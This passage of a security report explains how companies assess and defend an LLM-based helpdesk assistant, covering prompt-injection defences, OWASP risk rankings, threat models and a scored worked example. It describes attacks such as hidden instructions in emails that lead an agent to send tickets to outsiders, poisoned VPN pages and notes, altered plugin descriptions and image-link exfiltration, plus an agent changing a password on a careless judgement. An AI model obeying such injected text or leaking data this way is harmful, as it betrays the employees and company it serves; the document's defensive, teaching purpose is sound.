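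The concern is still reasonable. If the helpdesk asks for approval of 100 outgoing emails every working day and one malicious email appears each month, the reviewer will see about 2,000 genuine requests for each malicious one. CaMeL can reduce the number of requests by asking only when a call breaks a rule, such as when an unfamiliar address came from outside text. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes using a model that learns a user's preferences and predicts her decisions. This saves her time, but the model might approve an attack she never sees if it resembles her usual requests.

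### Enforced limits or several layers

Willison argues that only enforced limits are worth relying on. Attackers will look for what a detector misses, however high its success rate, and they can also deceive a second AI model that watches the first. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend building agents that do less.

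Opponents of enforced limits argue that they remove too much of an agent's usefulness. If an assistant completes only half its tasks, employees may switch to an unprotected one. Opponents would rather have a company combine several imperfect defences, so that an attack has to get past all of them. Meta favours ordinary software controls where they fit, but expects some valuable uses not to fit its rule, such as a background process that nobody has time to supervise. It is researching AI overseers for such cases.

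Adding layers of defence helps less if they miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but may still miss nearly 10% if the same wording gets past both. EchoLeak got past a classifier, a link filter and a browser policy, so even three different kinds of defence can fail against one attacker.

The company should decide how much usefulness to give up based on the possible damage. Training and filtering may be enough for an assistant that opens tickets, because staff can close an unnecessary one. But a layered defence with even a small failure rate is hard to justify for an assistant that could send personnel files to outsiders, when a few lines of code could block that entirely.

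### False answers within the rules

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the morning's emails about the VPN, and one of them falsely claims that the company has moved its login page. FIDES and CaMeL can stop that email from making the assistant contact an outsider, but they will still let the assistant include the false claim in the summary, because the employee asked for a summary of those emails. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that makes the summary come back empty. A stricter rule could require everything in an outgoing message to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't send a summary of any outside mail.

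False information can also affect which part of a fixed plan runs. If the plan is to open an urgent ticket when an email reports an outage, an outsider can trigger a ticket by emailing a false report. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their tests, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice led the agent to click through to a malicious website. The click was already in the plan, so the planning model's isolation didn't prevent it.

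FIDES also doesn't stop leaks through the order or timing of actions. If the agent contacts an outside service only when a personnel file mentions a dismissal, that service's operator can learn about the dismissal from the contact alone. Costa and colleagues consider a rule against all such leaks too restrictive, because it would block most outside calls after the agent had read anything private.

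An agent can also make a bad decision without breaking a rule. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tests, the user asked the agent to change the password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent changed it because one payment was large, without reading the transaction descriptions. The rules allowed the change because the agent had looked only at trusted data.

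## How a security assessment is carried out

Before choosing among these defences, a company has to know which threats its application faces and which would do the most harm. Assessors use four kinds of instrument to find out.

| Instrument | Input | Procedure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Staff's answers about current practice | Fixed rules match answers to risks | Relevant risks and suggested controls |
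| Ranked risk list | Expert votes and incident records | A publisher combines and ranks them | Common risks to check for, in order |
| Threat model | A description of one system | Assessors follow its data and ask what an attacker could do at each point | Threats to that system, with priorities |
| Control catalogue | The type of system and the protection it needs | Assessors select controls and check each one | A record of which controls work |

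A questionnaire is quick to fill in, but every company gets the same questions. A threat model takes much longer because someone has to find out how the system really works.

### Questionnaires

Google's *Risk Self Assessment*, part of its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), has 13 questions. The first is about how the organisation uses generative models, and each of the other 12 is linked to at least one of 15 risks. The resulting report separates the risks relevant to the organisation from those it has already mitigated, and suggests controls for each. Google offers it as a way to start conversations, not as professional advice.

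The only question about agents is whether the organisation builds or deploys agents or tools that can act on behalf of users. It is linked to the risks of prompt injection, sensitive data disclosure and "rogue actions", and no other question is linked to rogue actions. The wording doesn't distinguish an agent that can only look up a canteen menu from one that can email personnel files.

Much of the questionnaire is meant for organisations that train models. Five questions mention training, tuning or evaluation, and none mentions embeddings, vector stores or retrieval. Google defines data poisoning as altering the data sources used to train a model, so a false VPN page in the helpdesk's index doesn't fit the definition. The company could give good answers about its training data even if anyone on the staff can edit the documents its assistant quotes.

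Google's separate *Agent Risk Self Assessment* suits the helpdesk better. It covers seven topics: the agent's identity and permissions, records of its activity, user control, the model's built-in resistance to attack, limits on its tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing. All seven relate to two risks, rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure. An action counts as rogue whether it results from a model error or a hidden instruction, which makes sense because the same limits on tools contain both.

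The identity question is whether the agent has its own identity and narrow credentials, so answering it would reveal a helpdesk assistant that still used a shared account. Google explains how the mitigation helps for the other six topics, but its advice on testing is less useful because it only repeats the question.

Both questionnaires depend on honest and well-informed answers. A manager might say that the agent has guardrails because a supplier's brochure mentions them. An assessor can make the answers more reliable by asking for evidence with every "yes", such as the date and result of the last test.

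### Ranked risk lists

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications on 3 August. Respan, which sells tests for agents, advises assessors in its *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026) to name the feature of their application that makes each risk possible. If they can't find one, either the risk is out of scope or they have overlooked part of the system. The last column lists these features for the helpdesk.

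| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Helpdesk feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Incoming mail, chunks and tool descriptions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Personnel files and old tickets |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Email and ticket tools |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Plugins and the libraries they use |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Documents that many people can edit |
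| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A mailbox in which any message starts a run |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | VPN advice and ticket summaries |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | Developer's instructions and tool schemas |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Vector store and searchable notes |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A chat window that loads images |

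Unbounded consumption means someone can trigger resource-intensive computation without a limit. Improper output handling means another program uses the model's output without checking it, for example by loading an image from whatever address the output contains.

Earlier editions relied on votes by practitioners. This time the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, according to the security company ReversingLabs. It built classifiers to sort the reports, 6,639 of which (86%) contained enough detail. The vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because the project leaders didn't want one unusual year of data to overrule hundreds of practitioners.

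To see how much this weighting matters, suppose prompt injection scores 10 out of 10 in the vote and 1 in the incident record, while misinformation scores 2 in the vote and 9 in the incident record.

| | 75% vote, 25% incidents | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 7.75 | 5.5 |
| Misinformation | 3.75 | 5.5 |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that prompt injection would not have made OWASP's list by raw incident count alone. OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom while the incident record put it near the top, the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

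OWASP's explanation for the low count is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, because a small risk would also produce few incidents. The count could also be low because a vulnerability database mostly records flaws in widely used products, so it would miss an attack on one company's own assistant. Victims may not notice a theft, as with the broken image in EchoLeak. An attack that starts with a hidden instruction and ends with stolen files could also be filed under data disclosure. The contests described earlier show that people can hijack well-defended agents, which is a good reason to keep prompt injection high on the list, but they don't measure how often criminals try.

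Sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency have firmer support because the votes matched the incidents. Excessive agency also rose more than any other risk in the top five. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disputes the usual remedy for it. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", because an AI system with few powers can't find and repair its own security gaps. He would put more effort into noticing failures quickly and learning from them. This would also help the helpdesk, but it wouldn't undo the leak of a personnel file.

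Embeddings rank ninth in a list that covers all kinds of applications, including many that have no vector store, so the rank is weak evidence of how serious the risk is in an application built around one. None of these accounts gives the number of incidents that involved embeddings. Respan describes the entry as covering RAG, agent memory and caches that reuse answers to similar questions, because similarity search determines what the model reads in all of them.

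Assessors should record which edition of the OWASP list they used. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so a reader who has only the new list could misread last year's test report. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 edition maps each risk to nine other frameworks, which makes it easier to connect a finding to a company's existing controls.

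OWASP first published its separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Invicti, this list covers models that can call tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger further events, while the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application. The helpdesk assistant answers questions and also sends mail, so its assessors need both lists.

### Threat models

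A threat model starts from one particular system. Ward and Harguess adapt a method from Microsoft and apply it to a RAG system that answers employees' questions from company documents:

1. Define what the assessment covers and what the system is for.
2. Break the system into components and trace the data that flows between them.
3. Identify threats to each component.
4. Score each threat by likelihood and impact, and rank them.
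5. Add controls and score the remaining risk.

The team repeats the steps until the remaining risk is acceptable.

For the third step, assessors use OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. A risk list might only name poisoning, while ATLAS helps an assessor lay out the steps leading up to it, such as finding out how the company collects documents and preparing a text to plant. Each of these steps gives defenders a chance to notice or stop the attacker. ATLAS also gives every technique an identifier, so two assessors can tell whether they mean the same attack.

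Those identifiers are worth checking in the catalogue itself. Ward and Harguess also cite MITRE's list of software weaknesses, and they give entry CWE-1426 two different names, one about unvalidated AI output and the other about sensitive information in generated code.

Assessors calculate risk by multiplying likelihood by impact. The likelihood score reflects factors such as the skill an attacker needs, the opportunity to attack and the chance of detection.

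| Threat | Before controls | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.5 × 3 = 19.5 | 4.63 × 2.25 = 10.4 |
| Poisoning | 6.63 × 3 = 19.9 | 4.63 × 1.5 = 6.9 |

They estimate that both threats are high before the controls and low afterwards. They did not build the system and test the controls by attacking it, and they call such testing critical future work. The decimal places in the scores suggest more precision than the method has, and a company can't use the lower scores as evidence that the same controls would work for it.

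The paper's ranking of controls also needs care. It orders controls by how much each one forces attackers to change their methods, and puts adversarial training and testing at the top. Yet researchers who adapted their attacks broke most of the 12 published defences they tried, several of which relied on the model's behaviour. Most of the paper's controls are checks on prompts and documents, monitoring, and recovery plans. Its access rules are meant to prevent unauthorised edits, and the paper doesn't propose filtering the search by what each employee may read.

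The modelled system has no tools, so nothing in it corresponds to the helpdesk's email account. Ward and Harguess say that assessors should consider more threats than the two they covered. The helpdesk's team can follow their procedure but has to produce its own results.

### Control catalogues

After the team has chosen its controls, it needs to confirm that they exist and work. A verification standard lists requirements that a tester can check one at a time. OWASP has long had one for ordinary software, and its AI Security Verification Standard takes the same approach to AI systems. "Search results contain only chunks that the user may read" is a good requirement because a tester can log in as a user with few permissions and try to retrieve restricted chunks. "Protect the vector store" is too vague for anyone to tell when the company has met it.

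NIST has a much broader catalogue, SP 800-53, with controls for things like access, logging and incident response. Its controls are meant for all kinds of systems, so organisations use overlays to select and adapt them for a particular purpose. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to write overlays for AI. It began in 2025 as COSAiS and took its new name on 20 October 2026, after the executive order on the term "super intelligence".

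NIST proposes five overlays, covering generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. When NIST renamed the project, its page listed draft text for only one of them, an annotated outline on predictive models from January 2026. NIST lists no draft for either kind of agent, so the helpdesk's team will have to write its own requirements for tool descriptions and saved notes. The team can still use the general catalogue for accounts, backups and logs, which cover a good part of its risk.

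In September, OWASP (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. The aim is to extend its guidance on agents to controls that software enforces while an agent runs.

### The helpdesk's inventory and data flows

Suppose the company assesses the helpdesk assistant before adding any of the protections described so far. The team first lists everything the assistant uses, with an owner and an account for each item. This inventory includes the language and embedding models with their versions, the folders that the indexing job reads, the vector store and its backups, the saved notes, the mailbox, the tools, the plugins and the logs.

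The team should compile the inventory of data sources, tools and accounts from configuration files and account records, because people forget things. For example, it may discover that the indexing job reads the personnel department's folder, that the ticket tool uses a shared service account, and that a canteen plugin installed as a trial is loaded in the same sessions as the email tool.

Next comes a data-flow diagram, which shows each component as a box and each movement of data as an arrow. The team marks every arrow that crosses a trust boundary. Written as a table, the important arrows are:

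| From | To | Data | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Mailbox, then context | Email text | Anyone can write it |
| Document folders | Vector store | Chunks and vectors | The copy has lost its access rules |
| Vector store | Context | Retrieved chunks | The employee may not be allowed to read them |
| Model | Tool code, then mail and ticket systems | Proposed calls | Hostile text may have influenced them |
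| Plugin supplier | Context | Descriptions and results | The supplier can change them |
| Context | Notes, then later contexts | Summaries | An outsider's claim can outlast the session |
| Chat window | Any web server | Image addresses | They can carry data out |
| Vector store | Hosting company's backups | Chunks and vectors | The assistant's checks don't apply there |

For each arrow in the data-flow diagram, the team asks who can write the data, who can read it and what the receiving component does with it. The team then follows the arrows from end to end, since a path can be dangerous even if each arrow on it looks reasonable. For example, an email from a stranger can enter a context that also contains private tickets, then influence a tool call that sends an email to another stranger. On a slower path, text from an email is saved in a ticket, added to the index and retrieved in another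 employee's session months later.

### Six threats

The team now writes down specific threats and scores each one for likelihood and impact. In this example, likelihood runs from 1 (less than once in ten years) to 5 (every month), and impact from 1 (a nuisance) to 5 (a large leak of confidential data). The scores are invented. Earlier sections explain how each attack works.

| Threat | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Control | Test |
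|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee is shown part of a personnel file | 4 | 4 | 16 | Apply file permissions before the search | Log in with few permissions and ask about a marked sentence in a restricted file |
| A hidden instruction in an email sends tickets to an outsider | 3 | 5 | 15 | Block mail to outside addresses and images from outside servers | Send varied test emails, then inspect the outbox and network log |
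| A false page or note sends staff to a fake VPN site | 3 | 4 | 12 | Take security advice only from approved pages | Plant a harmless false page and note, then ask about VPN access in a new session |
| A plugin's changed description redirects email | 2 | 5 | 10 | Require approval of changes and keep the canteen plugin away from the email tool | Change a description on a test server and see whether the assistant loads it |
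| An employee reads or alters a colleague's ticket | 3 | 3 | 9 | Issue a token for each employee and task | Request a ticket that the test account can't open |
| Someone copies the vector store and reconstructs its text | 2 | 4 | 8 | Remove personnel files, restrict exports and encrypt backups | Try to connect without a login and to read a backup without the key |

The personnel file ranks first because an ordinary question about an office move can expose it without any attack. The likelihood of 3 for the email theft is a compromise. Anyone can email the helpdesk, and testers have hijacked many agents this way, but confirmed thefts are rare. An assessor who gave more weight to the practitioners' vote might choose 4, which would move the email theft to the top with a score of 20. OWASP used its weights to settle the same disagreement.

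Small changes in judgement can reorder the table, and multiplying likelihood by impact hides some differences between threats. A threat with a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 1 gets the same score as one with a likelihood of 1 and an impact of 5, though the company might easily tolerate a minor problem every month and not survive a rare disaster. The scores are good enough for deciding what to fix first, but a low score is a poor reason to ignore a threat with an impact of 5.

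A permission filter is ordinary code that should give the same result every time, so the team has to test every rule and every route to the data but needn't repeat each check hundreds of times. Testing whether the model obeys hidden instructions does take many attempts. To be 95% confident that an attack's success rate is below 1%, the team needs 299 independent attempts that all fail. The team should also adapt its attacks to the assistant being tested, since a real attacker would.

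The team can test the block on email to outside addresses without tricking the model. A short script replaces the model and requests an email to such an address, which the tool code should reject. If the code passes this test for every forbidden type of call, the result stays valid even if the company switches to a model that is easier to hijack.

A tester who has only the chat window cannot detect some threats. Respan points out that testing for poisoning and supply-chain risks requires access to the systems that build the application and take in its documents. It advises sorting the tests by the access they need and stating in the report what was not tested. Otherwise, a manager may assume that plugins the report doesn't mention have passed.

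### What each instrument would have missed

An assessor who used only one of the published instruments would have found some of the six threats and missed others. "Partly" means that the instrument raises the subject but wouldn't lead the assessor to the specific problem.

| Threat | Google's two questionnaires | OWASP's LLM list | Ward and Harguess's threat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel file shown to an employee | Partly | Yes | Partly |
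| Tickets emailed to an outsider | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| False VPN page or note | No | Yes | Yes |
| Changed plugin description | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Colleague's ticket | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copied vector store | No | Yes | Partly |

The ten entries in OWASP's list are broad enough to cover every row. The list could lead a team to ask the right question about access rules in the vector store, but only the inventory showed that the personnel folder was in the index. A team that stopped at the list would have no findings. The list also can't show that an old ticket carries a stranger's instructions into a later session, because that depends on how this company handles its tickets.

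The helpdesk's own threat model covers all six threats, but it can't include a component that isn't on the diagram, such as a plugin that an employee connects without telling anyone. It also assumes the file server's permissions are correct, so it would miss a salary spreadsheet in a folder open to the whole company.

A team working only from a general control catalogue would probably have dealt with the unencrypted backups and the shared account. It could have confirmed that every access control was in place and still missed the false VPN page, because the person who wrote it had permission to. Catalogues also tend to lag behind new kinds of system, as NIST's missing agent overlays show.

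A sensible order for a small team is to use the agent questionnaire to find obvious gaps, build the threat model, check it against both OWASP lists for omissions, and turn the chosen controls into testable requirements.

### Remaining risk and reassessment

After the controls pass their tests, the team scores the threats again. If a test hasn't been run or has failed, the old score stays.

| Threat | Score before | Score after | What remains |
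|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel file shown to an employee | 16 | 2 × 4 = 8 | Files with the wrong permissions on the file server |
| Tickets emailed to an outsider | 15 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Misleading mail to colleagues and unnecessary tickets |
| False VPN page or note | 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | A false claim that an approved author copies in |
| Changed plugin description | 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Malicious code in the ticket plugin |
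| Colleague's ticket | 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Errors in the rules that limit each task |
| Copied vector store | 8 | 2 × 3 = 6 | Text from manuals and old tickets |

It helps to record whether each control changes the likelihood or the impact score. Blocking outside mail leaves the likelihood of a hijacking at 3, because the model is as easy to fool as before, but lowers the impact from 5 to 3. The permission filter makes a leak less likely but doesn't reduce the harm if one happens. The largest remaining risk is misleading mail to colleagues, which was easy to overlook while the tickets could still leave the company.

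A named person then has to accept the remaining risk, pay to reduce it or remove the feature. This should be someone who answers for the consequences, such as the head of IT, not the developer who wants to launch. They might accept a few unnecessary tickets but require a person to approve every email that asks a colleague to do something. The record should include the model versions, the edition of each list, the number of attack attempts and everything left untested.

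The assessment describes the assistant on one date. The team should reopen it when:

- the company or its supplier changes the language model or the embedding model
- someone adds a tool, a plugin or a source of documents
- the assistant gets wider permissions, such as the right to email outsiders
- an incident affects this assistant or a similar product
- a year has passed since the last assessment, because attackers improve even when the assistant stays the same.

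A change usually affects only part of the assessment. A new embedding model requires rerunning the retrieval tests and rechecking the minimum similarity, but it doesn't affect the ticket tokens. Permission to email outsiders affects much more of the assessment, because it removes the control that lowered the ticket theft from 15 to 9.

Between assessments, the logs can show that an assumption was wrong. For example, the team gave the email theft a likelihood of 3. If the tool code rejects emails to unknown outside addresses every week, either attackers are getting through to the model or the assistant is making mistakes by itself. The team should find out which before the yearly review.
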